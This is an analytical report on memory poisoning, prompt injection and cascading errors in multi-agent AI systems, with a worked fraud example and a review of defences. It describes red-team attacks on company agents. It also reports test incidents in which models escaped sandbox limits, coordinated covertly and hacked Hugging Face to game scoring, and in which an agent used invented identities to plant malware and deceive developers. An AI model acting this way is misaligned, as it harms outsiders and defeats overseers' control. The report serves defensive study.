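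The malicious add-ons for OpenClaw had less to do with the model. OpenClaw users can extend the agent with "skills", packages that contain instructions for a task and sometimes programs to run. In February 2026, researchers at VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, found skills that posed as helpful automation but contained backdoors, password stealers and remote-access tools. Because this was conventional malware, Mandiant recommends automated scanning. Scanning is less effective against the poisoned written instructions described in Microsoft's 2026 taxonomy. Mandiant's short account shows that criminals tried this method, but not that it worked well, because it gives no number of victims.

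Criminals who want free use of a company's AI models have little reason to trick an agent. Google's researchers say that some people have manipulated customer-support chatbots into doing unauthorised work such as writing code, but those who steal on a larger scale use stolen keys instead. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes one thief who made over 500,000 model calls in less than eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million. Some of these intruders also created accounts so that they could return later. One disguised such an account as an internal tool for reducing bills, a very simple false identity meant to fool any employee who read the list of accounts.

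Attackers have also begun to use their own agents. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that one attacker built a group of agents inside a victim's cloud environment and collected thousands of credentials in under six hours. In November, Google described a server whose agents compared web applications before and after security updates, worked out what the updates had fixed, and wrote and launched attacks without human involvement. Attackers set up these agents themselves, so the incidents are not evidence that company agents are easy to mislead. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) quotes Google as saying that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same", with stolen credentials and unpatched software as examples. Faster attacks are still a problem for a company that needs two weeks to notice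 an intruder.

### Tests on companies' own agents

Mandiant also attacks its clients' systems with their permission. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* describes one such test, from Mandiant's September report, on an internal assistant that managed code repositories and the automated systems that build and release software. The testers persuaded the assistant that it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it an access token for an outside GitHub repository they controlled. The assistant then copied sensitive internal repositories to the outside one.

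The transfer was allowed because the company had approved GitHub as a destination. Approving a whole website doesn't distinguish the company's account on it from a stranger's.

The testers told the assistant the truth, but their statement was its only evidence, and a thief could have typed the same sentence. This was a case of false authority, although the assistant's own permissions were real, as they were in the Now Assist attack.

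An earlier edition of Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), from March, describes a test that comes closer to memory poisoning. The testers found that they could change another person's profile in an application by altering the user ID in a request. They saved a malicious prompt in the profile, and the application's agent then emailed the testers that person's private data at every login. The prompt was in a profile field instead of the agent's own memory, but the effect was much the same because it persisted between sessions and needed no further action from the testers.

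In another test, a flaw in an agent's tool let the team obtain the key the agent used to look up service tickets. Kutscher, a Mandiant vice-president, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Rush is Reviving Old Cybersecurity Mistakes, Mandiant VP Warns* that his testers had also seen systems that let an attacker change how data was classified. Software that blocks confidential files from leaving the company relies on those labels, so an attacker who relabels a file can get it past the block. Microsoft's first taxonomy included a hypothetical case in which agents lost such a label by accident.

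These tests are better evidence than laboratory experiments in one respect, because the agents had real permissions in working companies. They don't measure how common the weaknesses are, since Mandiant does not publish the number of tests that found nothing. They also don't indicate how long a real attack would last, because the testers, unlike real attackers, told the client what they had done.

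### An accounting agent with no attacker

The same September report describes an accident at a global financial-services company. According to Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, the company used an agent to reconcile anomalies in its accounting ledger and gave it read and write access to its internal billing databases. The agent came across a corrupted null value, a field that should have been properly empty but wasn't. The tool it used to format the record failed, and the agent kept retrying instead of stopping.

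The loop made more than 15,000 expensive calls to outside services in under an hour, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions. The failure did not involve memory or false identity.

Churchill, whose company runs its own agents, blames the disruption on the agent's write access. This is plausible, but a flood of requests can also slow down a database for other users. Neither he nor Help Net Security says whether the agent wrote anything false. That matters for the cleanup, because a slow database recovers when the loop stops, but somebody has to correct any wrong ledger entries.

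He also argues, too strongly, that adversarial testing could not have found the problem because there was no adversary. A tester could have given the agent a damaged record and watched what it did, as testers of ordinary software routinely do.

An attacker could cause a similar loop on purpose. The security company Forcepoint simulated a research agent reading a poisoned source that kept suggesting more topics to look up. SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption* reports that the agent made 500 calls, at a simulated cost of $10, and stopped there only because Forcepoint had set that limit for the demonstration. With stricter limits, it made one call. Forcepoint had not seen this attack in practice.

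### Agents that attacked outsiders

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability and had limited their network access to installing software packages. According to *Dead drops in public*, a security vendor's article in SC Media, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the package system, reached the internet, and took over an unsecured server. They used that server to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained administrator control of several of its internal groups of servers.

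The article describes the attacker as a single agent, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents joined the attack. They were among about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. No outsider had compromised them.

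Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI did, and later recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, dated between 9 and 13 July. It disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company established only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

Both companies describe the break-in as an attempt to cheat on the test. METR thinks the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked and were less concerned with stealing the answers. The agents coordinated by writing to a shared location, much as company agents with no direct link can affect one another through a shared case file.

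A second case, later the same month, centered on false identity. The UK's AI Security Institute was testing an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with full internet access and its cyber-security safeguards off. The agent's task was to take control of a practice network. It noticed that a real developer's email address used a domain it had seen inside the test, and wrongly concluded that infecting his software would help.

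Between 25 and 28 July, the agent created GitHub accounts and email addresses for invented people. Under one of these names, it submitted a code change containing malware to the developer's project, myNetwork. It also sent deceptive emails to him and another developer, and hid an instruction for his coding agent in a report about a second project. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, spotted the malware and warned the developer. The agent argued with Demir, then used a second invented person to support the first. Demir told Reuters that he began to doubt himself and did not realise he was arguing with an AI.

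He ran the code in a safe environment and confirmed that it was malicious, and the developer rejected it. The Institute's preliminary investigation found no real harm. The second account is the most worrying part for a company, because many approval processes rely on a second person agreeing with the first, which offers little protection if one agent controls both accounts.

The servers and people affected were real, but both cases happened during tests of dangerous abilities, with safeguards deliberately reduced. They therefore can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary support agent would behave like this.

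### How much memory poisoning happens outside laboratories?

David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, thinks criminals are not yet using memory poisoning widely. He told IT Pro, for its article *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, that most demonstrations come from researchers, which gives companies some time to prepare.

The criminal cases above support his view. The Drift thief used stolen tokens to reach hundreds of companies, and the nx attacker became an administrator in less than three days. Attackers who can do that have little reason to plant a false note and wait for an agent to retrieve it.

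The closest criminal parallel comes from a group Google calls UNC6780. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that the group's malware adds or changes files in the hidden project folders that coding assistants use. Cisco's MemoryTrap did something similar to Claude Code's memory files. But the article says the group chose these folders to avoid detection among a developer's other files, and if the assistant never reads the malware's files as instructions, the folders only hide them. Mandiant separately reports that the group has used prompt injection against coding assistants, so it may well be using the folders both to hide files and to instruct the assistant.

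The opposing view is that attacks happen but nobody records them. Kasabji himself gives a reason for this, which is that a poisoned memory may leave no malware, stolen password or compromised account for ordinary security tools to find. Suppose that n attacks take place and that each has an independent chance d of somebody recognising and reporting it. The chance of no reports at all is

P(no reports) = (1 − d)ⁿ

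If each attack has a 5% chance of being reported, 100 attacks would almost certainly produce at least one report, because the chance of none is 0.6%. If each has a 0.1% chance, even 1,000 attacks would leave a 37% chance of no reports. A shortage of reports is therefore not good evidence that attacks are rare unless companies are reasonably good at noticing them.

Mandiant's March report suggests that many are not. Its consultants found that companies generally had no register of their AI systems, standard scanners often missed the parts specific to AI, and security teams did not know where to start. Mandiant tells those teams to ask developers for records of which tools an agent used and in what order, which implies that many teams don't have these records. Without them, a team is unlikely to know which stored note an agent read before it acted.

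Companies may also record an attack under another name. If a criminal had carried out Mandiant's user-profile test, investigators would have found a flaw that let one user edit another's profile and could reasonably have recorded the attack as an access control failure. Two databases already list BodySnatcher under different headings.

Kasabji is probably right about criminals who want money quickly, because their current methods are fast and still work. His view is less convincing for spies, who want to stay unnoticed for as long as possible. Mandiant's median dwell time in 2025 was 122 days, both for cyber-espionage cases and for North Korean IT workers hired under false pretences. *Mandiant's 2026 Threats Report* warns that companies commonly keep logs for only 90 days. More than half of those intrusions went undetected for longer than that.

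A planted note could easily do the same. If an agent saves false bank details for a supplier on 1 January and first uses them on 1 June, a company that keeps logs for 90 days will have deleted the record of the original email in early April. Investigators would find a wrong payment and an agent that treated the details as correct, and they might well attribute the payment to a model error.

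## How one poisoned case record reaches identity and billing: a worked example

Norvale is an invented online furniture shop, with invented rules and figures. Three AI agents handle most of its customer service. None of the incidents described so far led from a false note in an agent's memory all the way to a payment, so this example combines steps that researchers have mostly demonstrated separately.

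### What each agent may do

| Agent | May read | May write | May delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Customers' messages, case records, its own memory | Case notes, case status, its own memory | Account changes to the identity agent, refunds to the billing agent |
| Identity | Account details, requests from the support agent | Email addresses, phone numbers, passwords, the date of the last identity check | Nothing |
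| Billing | Orders, payments, account details | Refunds of up to $250 | Larger refunds to a member of staff |

These permissions are fairly careful. The support agent talks to strangers but can't change an account or move money. Before it requests a change of email address, it is supposed to send a code to the phone number on the account and have the customer repeat it. The billing agent pays only if the account has passed an identity check within the past day. Refunds go to the customer's card or, if the card has expired, are issued as a gift card sent to the email address on the account.

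### From a case note to a gift card

Someone opens a case about a late delivery and mentions in passing that Norvale has "already verified" everyone who moved over from its old loyalty scheme. The claim is false, but it stays in the case record after the support agent answers the delivery question.

| Step | What the agent treats as true | Permission it uses | What the log shows | Why it looks normal |
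|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The support agent closes the case and saves a summary to memory | Members of the old scheme are already verified | Writing to its own memory | A closed case and one new note | It saves notes from many cases every day |
| 2. A week later, an impostor says he belonged to the scheme and has lost access to his email. The support agent retrieves the note, skips the code and asks for a new address | This customer needs no further check | Reading its memory, delegating to the identity agent | A request to change the address of a "verified customer" | People lose access to old email accounts all the time |
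| 3. The identity agent changes the address and enters today as the date of the last check | The support agent has checked the customer | Writing to account details | A successful change at the request of a known agent | The right agent asked in the right way |
| 4. The support agent asks for a $200 refund on a damaged chair, and the billing agent sends a gift card | The account passed an identity check today | Paying refunds of up to $250 | A refund below the limit, to a recently checked account | It meets every billing rule |
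| 5. The support agent closes the second case and saves a summary | Norvale verified a scheme member and refunded him | Writing to case records and memory | A case resolved at the first contact | Managers like quick resolutions |

No agent exceeds its permissions. The support agent breaks the rule about the code, but only because its own memory contains an apparent exception. The evidence for the false claim seems to get stronger at each step. The claim starts as a stranger's remark, then becomes a note in the company's own memory, a request from another agent, and finally a date in the account database. The date does the most damage because the field doesn't record a reason, so the billing agent can't tell whether the date reflects a real check or an unverified claim about a loyalty scheme.

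Something similar can happen without an attacker. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical chatbot that asks a booking agent for a trip to Sydney without saying where the traveller is starting from. The booking agent assumes he is an executive at head office and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. A form with a field for the departure airport would have prevented this, because an empty field makes the booking agent stop and ask. A "verified" field would not trigger that stop at Norvale, because the support agent would fill in "yes".

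Investigators would also struggle to find the cause. Reid and colleagues give three reasons why investigators may be unable to trace a failure to one agent: the records are incomplete, the records are complete but the decisive step is hard to spot, or no single step was decisive. At Norvale, the decisive step is recorded in a one-line entry about a saved note, made a week before the first bad refund and in a different system. Mandiant's runaway accounting agent left thousands of repeated calls in its log, but here every call succeeds the first time and isn't repeated.

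### The cost in refunds

The loss in refunds is

L = N × r × a × v × D

where N is the number of cases a day, r the share in which the support agent retrieves the false note, a the share of those that get past the identity agent, v the average refund, and D the number of days before somebody finds the note. With invented values of 400 cases, 5%, 90% and $200, Norvale pays 18 bad refunds a day, or $3,600. After 30 days it has paid 540 of them and lost $108,000.

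The formula covers only the last two of the four stages of memory poisoning, retrieval and action, because it starts with the note already in memory. It also counts every case that gets past the identity agent as a fraud that ends in a refund. But the support agent would also retrieve the note when genuine members of the old scheme wrote in. If impostors were behind only a quarter of the 18 refunds, the loss would be $27,000.

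| What changes | Bad refunds a day | Days until found | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | 30 | $108,000 |
| Staff find the note the next day | 18 | 1 | $3,600 |
| Dwell time equals Mandiant's overall median for 2025 | 18 | 14 | $50,400 |
| Dwell time equals Mandiant's median for espionage | 18 | 122 | $439,200 |
| The identity agent accepts half the requests | 10 | 30 | $60,000 |
| The identity agent accepts one request in ten | 2 | 30 | $12,000 |
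| An independent check stops 95% of the bad refunds | 0.9 | 30 | $5,400 |
| The same check, and staff investigate the failures | 0.9 | 2 | $360 |

The last two rows show that the inputs affect each other. An independent check would stop about 17 refunds a day, and 17 failed checks on members of one old loyalty scheme should prompt someone to investigate. The check therefore reduces the loss both by blocking payments and by shortening the dwell time. But it has to be independent of the case record, the support agent's memory and anything written because of them. Looking up only the date of the last identity check would stop nothing, because the identity agent has just entered today's date.

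A thief who takes more each day also gets caught sooner. Suppose that Norvale normally pays 60 refunds a day, or 420 a week, and that refunds occur randomly and independently. The weekly total would then have a standard deviation of √420, or about 20. Eighteen bad refunds a day add 126 a week, about six standard deviations, and a clerk who compared weekly totals would almost certainly notice. Two a day add only 14, which is well within the usual variation. The thief who takes 18 a day is caught after a week with $25,200, while the one who takes two a day is caught after 122 days with $48,800. Real refund totals vary more than this because of sales and holidays, so a patient thief could take even more without being noticed.

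### What the refund total misses

After 30 days, 540 accounts have an impostor's email address on file. The owners can't reset their passwords, and the impostors can read the owners' order histories and home addresses. Cancelling the gift cards would recover some of the money but would not restore the owners' access.

Norvale also has 540 case records that describe a scheme member as verified. The support agent saves notes from those cases too, so copies of the claim build up in its memory, as they did in *MemoryDojo*. The agent might then retrieve a copy in more cases. If the retrieval rate rose from 5% to 8%, the daily loss would rise from $3,600 to $5,760. The formula doesn't include this increase because it keeps r fixed.

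Norvale's staff then have to find the affected customers. If the logs show which notes the support agent retrieved in each case, staff need to review 600 cases, including the 60 that the identity agent turned down. Otherwise, they would have to review all 12,000 cases from the month. Using invented figures of ten minutes a case and $50 an hour, reviewing 600 cases would cost $5,000, while reviewing all 12,000 would cost $100,000, nearly as much as the refunds themselves.

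A false note could also lead an agent to turn away honest customers, which would make the refund total look better. *A single poisoned memory entry can corrupt an AI agent at scale*, a post by the software vendor RaftLabs, reports 88.9% wrongful denials after one bad memory entry at the 11th of 250 claims. This can't be a share of all 239 later claims in a single run, because 212 denials would be 88.7% and 213 would be 89.1%. It must describe a smaller group or an average over several runs.

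### Experiments on how agents are connected

Norvale's losses depend on the identity and billing agents accepting what the support agent sends them. Several teams have tested how easily a fault spreads among agents arranged in a chain, where each passes its work to the next; a star, where one central agent deals with all the others; or a mesh, where they all exchange messages.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent faulty in each of six existing systems. They either rewrote its instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes, or intercepted its messages and put errors into about a fifth of the lines. The systems used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o to write code, solve maths problems, translate sentences and judge other models' answers. On average, performance fell by 23.7% in chains, by 10.5% in groups whose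 agents all talked to one another, and by 5.5% in hierarchies, where a senior agent oversaw the others.

Huang and colleagues think the hierarchies did well because the senior agent saw several answers to the same question and could reject the odd one out. Norvale also has a central agent, but its support agent never gets a second opinion on whether a customer is verified. The comparison may also exaggerate the hierarchies' advantage. The team tested only two systems of each type, and it tested one of the chains and one of the flat groups only on code, the task that suffered most from errors.

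In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found almost the opposite. They connected six agents running GPT-4o-mini, one of which kept arguing for wrong answers, and had them discuss each question for ten turns. On 153 simple facts, the average accuracy of the five honest agents fell from 93% to 84% in a chain, the best of the five arrangements, and from 95% to 67% in a star, the worst. On maths problems, the arrangements finished within three points of one another, and the one in which every agent talked to every other did best.

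The two studies measured different things, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Huang and colleagues scored only the final result, and in their chains the faulty agent wrote the work that all the later agents built on. Yu and colleagues averaged over all the honest agents, and in a chain some of those are several steps from the attacker. The final result is more relevant to Norvale's refunds because only the billing agent issues them. The average is a better guide to the cleanup, which depends on how many agents and records have taken in the false claim.

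Some of the protection in these experiments comes from averaging, which would not help Norvale. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) had agents track a changing number, and chains accumulated 1.77 times as much error as stars and 1.69 times as much as meshes. Its theory predicts a ratio of √k when the system combines estimates from k agents with independent errors, or 2 for the four agents it assumes. If all four had read the same false note, they would make the same error, and combining their answers would not reduce it.

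#### One false claim in six frameworks

In the experiment most like Norvale's case, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (*From Spark to Fire*, 2026) gave the first agent in a group a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, then counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five of the six frameworks they tested, every agent did, including in some groups where one agent's job was to review the others' work.

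In two star-shaped frameworks, a false claim reached every agent when it started with the central one. When it started with an outer agent, it reached only 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other. At Norvale, the central agent is the support agent, which is also the only one that reads messages from strangers.

Xie and colleagues put the notice in the first agent's standing instructions, which agents are trained to follow, so a customer's remark would probably succeed less often. In a separate test, they planted false claims in ordinary messages. A bare claim corrupted the final result in under 12% of runs in every setting but one, where it did so in 47%. When they made the claim sound official, it succeeded in 32% to 52% of runs in CrewAI and in 85% to 100% in the other five frameworks. Norvale's 90% acceptance rate is therefore believable only if the identity agent receives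 the claim as a company fact, as it does by step 3.

They also derive a rule for when a false claim will spread:

βρ(A) > δ

Here β is the chance that an agent adopts the claim from another agent that already relies on it, and δ is the chance that an agent drops it in a given round. A is a table of which agents read which others' output. Its spectral radius, ρ(A), measures how quickly the number of routes through the network grows as the routes get longer. Unlike the equation in *Agent Smith*, this rule accounts for which agents are connected.

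Suppose Norvale's support agent only sent requests, and the identity and billing agents never replied. Every route would end at billing, so ρ(A) would be zero and the rule would predict no growth. The bad refunds would still go out, because the claim has to reach the billing agent only once. If the other two agents report their results back to the support agent, as they normally would, ρ(A) rises to 1.62. With β at 0.9, the left side of the rule is 1.46. Since δ is a probability and can't exceed 1, the rule predicts that the claim will spread however often the agents drop it. The rule is an approximation for the early part of an outbreak and can't be taken literally with three agents, but it does show why step 5 matters. The reports sent back to the support agent allow a single mistake to keep spreading.

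Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct with time. In their test, a false claim had affected 1.0 rounds of work when they stepped in at step 2 and 3.9 when they waited until step 6. That number was bound to rise because it counts the affected work produced before the correction. It measures how much work needs cleaning up, which is already a problem for Norvale, but not whether agents resist correction.

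#### Better models, and better measurements

The model may matter more than the arrangement. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored at most 3% on its measure of harm in any arrangement. Qwen3-VL scored 37% in a star and about 20% in a chain or mesh, while a 70-billion-parameter Llama model did worst in a mesh. A company that copied the safest arrangement from a study of one model could increase harm if it used a different model.

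GPT-5.4's result is less reassuring for Norvale because the test did not closely match Norvale's problem. The agents in the test had private memories and faced openly harmful tasks, which a well-trained model can refuse. Norvale's agents receive polite, ordinary requests that rest on a false fact, and these requests are more like the forged records in Wang and Mannby's tests.

Most of these studies also judge a system mainly by its answers, which can hide what happened inside it. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) points out that different patterns of adopting and correcting an error can lead to the same final result. Norvale's identity agent correctly turns down two cases a day, but the support agent has still relied on the false note in those cases and will keep doing so. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) instead follows a single claim and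 records whether each agent received it, used it, passed it on or corrected it. A company would need the same four facts to replace Norvale's invented 5% and 90% with measured values.

### The claim that one agent corrupted 87% of decisions

Articles about memory poisoning often repeat a far more alarming figure, that one compromised agent corrupted 87% of downstream decisions within four hours, but they disagree about its source. Rotalabs credits a simulation that Galileo AI ran in December 2025. Nino's *AI Agent Memory Poisoning*, whose headline changes the claim to 87% of systems failing, credits Obsidian Security, as cited by Vectra AI. CyborgNinja1's *87% Compromised in 4 Hours* credits the same source as Nino's post and opens with almost the same sentence, so the two shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

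Galileo, which sells software for monitoring agents, published *Why Multi-Agent AI Systems Fail and How to Prevent Cascading Errors* (Wells, 2025) that December. The article describes no simulation of a compromised agent and doesn't mention 87% or four hours. Its closest figure is a range of failure rates, from 41% to 86.7%, based on 1,642 recorded runs.

Those runs probably come from academic work on ordinary failures. An earlier article by Galileo (2025) mentions more than 1,600 annotated runs in connection with MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues (2025) present in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* Wells also sorts failures into three groups that closely match MAST's categories. Cemri and colleagues studied agents doing coding, maths and general tasks. A failure rate of 86.7% in their study would mean that the agents got most of their tasks wrong, not that an attacker had corrupted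 their decisions.

Somebody may have rounded 86.7% up to 87% and attached it to a story about a compromised agent, but this is only a guess, and it doesn't explain the four hours. The two figures are easy to mix up. Intelligibberish's *Multi-Agent AI Systems Fail Up to 87% of the Time* (2026) uses 87% as a failure rate in its headline and as a share of corrupted decisions in its text.

Even if the simulation took place, the claim as it circulates can't support any conclusion about real companies. It leaves out how many agents there were, which model they used, how they were connected and what counted as a corrupted decision. A figure of 87% would be unsurprising for a handful of agents that all read each other's messages, since five of the six frameworks in *From Spark to Fire* reached 100%. The four-hour figure means little unless we know how fast the agents worked. Microsoft Research notes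 that information given to one agent can spread across a network in minutes, while a note about an old loyalty scheme might go unused for a week until a suitable customer appears. Nino also calls the finding the first measurement of how quickly memory poisoning can cascade, although Gu and colleagues had published infection curves for poisoned picture albums in early 2024.

At Norvale, 4.5% of cases lead to bad refunds, and if the retrieval rate is fixed, that share is the same after four hours as after 30 days. For the share to reach 87%, the support agent would have to retrieve the false note in about 97% of all cases, including those where the customer only asks about a delivery date.

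## Detecting, containing and undoing a cascade

Early defences against injection mostly checked one piece of text at a time and blocked it if it looked like an attack. Norvale could have filtered every customer's message this way and still lost the money, because a remark about an old loyalty scheme doesn't look like an attack. By 2026, much of the advice to companies was based on the assumption that some agent will eventually follow a false instruction or believe false information, so the company has to limit the consequences.

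### What filters catch

Dash and colleagues tried four prompt-injection filters on their memory-poisoning cases. They split the attacks into conspicuous ones, which contain a command or repeat a claim many times, and disguised ones, which look like ordinary facts, past cases or procedures.

| Filter | All attacks caught | Conspicuous attacks caught | Disguised attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged |
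|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38% | 52% | 18% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 23% | 29% | 11% | 53% |
| CommandSans | 52% | 68% | 28% | 45% |
| PromptArmor | 68% | 84% | 43% | 1% |
| PIGuard, retrained on memory poisoning | 48% | 48% | 47% | 5% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61% | 73% | 43% | 9% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 62% | 74% | 42% | 3% |

DataFilter flagged a larger share of harmless texts than of attacks, so it did worse than random guessing. PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter model as a guard, did best, but most of its alerts would still be false because attacks are rare. If 10 messages in 10,000 are poisoned, it will catch about 7 of them and flag about 100 harmless ones, so about one alert in 16 will be a real attack.

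Retraining more than doubled the share of disguised attacks that PIGuard caught, though it also produced many more false alarms. Dash and colleagues considered the improvement small and concluded that the weakness is structural, which their figures only partly support. A filter can evidently learn what such attacks tend to look like, but it still can't determine whether a statement such as "members of the old scheme are already verified" is true.

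Torres and colleagues found an even wider gap with their GhostWriter emails. PromptArmor, running on a ChatGPT model, caught 85% of the emails that gave blunt instructions but only 6% of those that stated false facts or asked politely. DataFilter caught none of the GhostWriter emails.

### Training models to resist

A model that resists injection protects every route into the agent, including routes the company has forgotten. It needs no configuration, and it can use context in ways that fixed rules can't, for example by treating a mention of passwords in an invoice as suspicious. A small firm that can't redesign its agent can still benefit by switching to a newer model.

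There has been progress. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted most of the MemPoison attacks in Hermes, and the models that Wang and Mannby tested ignored explicit instructions planted in files.

The main objection is that a good test result may show only that nobody has yet attacked the defence properly. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. The attackers could try repeatedly and learn from each failure. A stranger writing to a help desk gets much less feedback, so 90% is probably too high for a single email, but it is a fair warning about a determined attacker.

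Training models to ignore commands also does little about false records, such as Wang and Mannby's forgeries, which contained no commands to ignore.

### Restricting what injected text can do

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) assume in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* that any model that reads outside text may obey it. Their system, CaMeL, therefore keeps that model away from decisions. Suppose an office worker asks her assistant to send Priya the delivery date from a supplier's latest email:

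1. A planning model sees the worker's request but no emails. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts the date, looks up Priya's address and sends her the date.
2. Ordinary software runs the program line by line.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns only the date.
4. The software labels each value with its source and with who may see it. Anything computed from that value inherits the label.
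5. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against the company's rules. One rule might be that an address may come from the worker's contacts but not from an email. If a call breaks a rule, the software blocks it or asks the worker.

If the email also contains an instruction to forward her inbox to a stranger, the instruction has no effect, because the planning model never reads it and the model that does read it can't send anything. This holds however cleverly the attacker writes, and no filter or training method can guarantee the same.

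CaMeL completed somewhat fewer of the tasks in AgentDojo than an undefended system did, 77% compared with 84%. Tasks such as "do whatever this email asks" are difficult for it because the planner would have to read the email to know the next step. Somebody also has to write the rules, and if they are too strict, the worker will get so many questions that she stops reading them.

This design suits a help desk poorly because the person making the request is a stranger. At Norvale, the planning model would treat the impostor's message as its user's instructions. Norvale would have to write the plans for address changes and refunds itself and let customers supply only values, such as an order number. This would be safer but would bring back much of the fixed workflow that the agent replaced.

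CaMeL also can't verify that a value is true. If the supplier's email gives the wrong date, Priya receives the wrong date. The labels could help later if they stayed with the data, but an ordinary memory summary drops them. If Norvale's note had kept the label "unverified customer", a rule could have stopped the identity agent from relying on the note.

### Using ordinary identity and access controls

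The criminal cases of 2025 and 2026 are the best argument for established controls. Most of the thieves used stolen tokens or roles with too many permissions, which security staff have dealt with for decades. Access controls still apply when an attacker has manipulated the model, auditors know how to check them, and most companies already own the software.

**Verifiable identity** means an agent proves who it is with a cryptographic key. The company issues the key when it sets up the agent, and the software around the model uses it to sign every message. The receiver checks the signature against a list that no agent can edit. Microsoft recommends this for high-risk systems instead of recognising an agent by its position in the workflow.

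The signature should cover the recipient, the action, the amount, the time and a number that the sender uses only once. The receiver can then detect whether someone changed a $20 refund to $200 on the way, and can recognise a copy of an old message.

**Narrow, short-lived permissions** limit what a thief can do with a stolen token. Suppose a token allows refunds of up to $250 each and the billing system accepts ten an hour. If the token lasts 30 days, the thief can take up to $1.8 million. If it lasts an hour, the limit is $2,500. If it covers only one named order, the thief gets one refund. Short lifetimes help less when the thief has broken into the system that issues or stores the tokens, because he can take the next one.

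With **independent checks at handover**, the receiving agent looks for its own evidence. Norvale's identity agent could query the text-message system to check whether it sent a code to the customer's phone and received the right one back, instead of relying on the support agent's claim.

Companies also need to control what they install. Microsoft recommends that they keep an inventory of every component an agent uses, including its prompt templates and tool descriptions. It also recommends verifying the signatures of MCP servers and plugins, scanning tool descriptions for hidden instructions, and pinning the version of each component so that changes get noticed. Treating tool descriptions as code in this way is sensible because the agent acts on them.

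The first two controls would not have protected Norvale. Every agent was genuine, so every signature would have been valid, and a system that issued one token per refund would have issued one for the $200 gift card. Only the independent check would have stopped the payment, because it doesn't depend on the support agent's poisoned memory.

A company with a limited budget should start with access controls, because they address what criminals already do and also limit the damage from mistakes. Restricting agents by design matters most where one agent both reads strangers' messages and can trigger account changes. Better training helps and usually arrives with the next model, but it shouldn't be the only safeguard between a customer's message and a payment.

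### Asking a person

Microsoft's red team often got past human approval by wearing down the people who gave it, or by splitting an attack into steps that each looked harmless. Microsoft's answer is to redesign the approval process:

- Ordinary software decides when to ask, so that an attacker can't talk the model out of asking.
- The screen splits a combined action into its parts.
- The summary comes from the actual tool calls, because the agent's own description may repeat the attacker's story.
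- Actions that are hard to reverse or affect many systems need stricter approval.
- The company watches for unusual numbers or patterns of requests.

Under these rules, a clerk at Norvale who might otherwise see only "Refund for verified customer, $200" would see that the email address changed an hour ago, that the system has no record of sending a code, and that the gift card will go to the new address. She would then have a good chance of stopping the refund.

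Microsoft gives no test results for the new design, so it isn't clear how much better people would do with it. Tiered approval should help by reducing the number of requests, since a clerk can read 15 a day but probably won't read 400.

### Deciding what an agent may remember

With **authenticated writes**, software accepts a new memory only from an identified source that is allowed to change that kind of fact. A customer could tell Norvale that she prefers morning deliveries, but only the head of customer service could change who counts as verified. Dash and colleagues call precise limits on what an agent may store the simplest first line of defence. They infer this from OpenClaw, which saves less than Hermes and was much harder to poison, but they did not test such limits as a defence.

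**Provenance** is a record of where each memory came from. According to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*, the security vendor Forcepoint proposes storing each memory with its source, the type of source, whether a user confirmed it, and a risk score. Phrases such as "from now on" raise the score, as does a contact or web domain new to the agent. Checking for such phrases would catch clumsy attacks but miss Norvale's false note, which contains none. Checking for new contacts would also raise the score for every honest new supplier.

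The label must also pass to anything the agent writes using that memory. A cautious rule gives a new note the trust level of its least trusted source:

trust(new note) = min(trust of each source)

If a note draws on a company manual rated 1.0 and a customer's message rated 0.2, the note gets the lower rating, 0.2. The rule is safe, but nearly every help desk case includes a customer's message. After a few months, almost all of the agent's notes would have the lowest rating, and the rating would no longer separate good notes from bad. Staff would need a way to confirm the useful ones.

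**Expiry** makes old memories count for less or removes them. One common formula halves a memory's weight every h days:

w(t) = w₀ × 2^(−t/h)

With a half-life h of 30 days, Norvale's false note still has 85% of its weight when the impostor writes a week later, and 6% after 122 days. Expiry therefore hardly helps unless the attacker waits much longer than a week, and it makes useful notes fade at the same rate. It also fails if the agent copies the note, because a copy saved on day 29 starts again at full weight unless it inherits the original's date.

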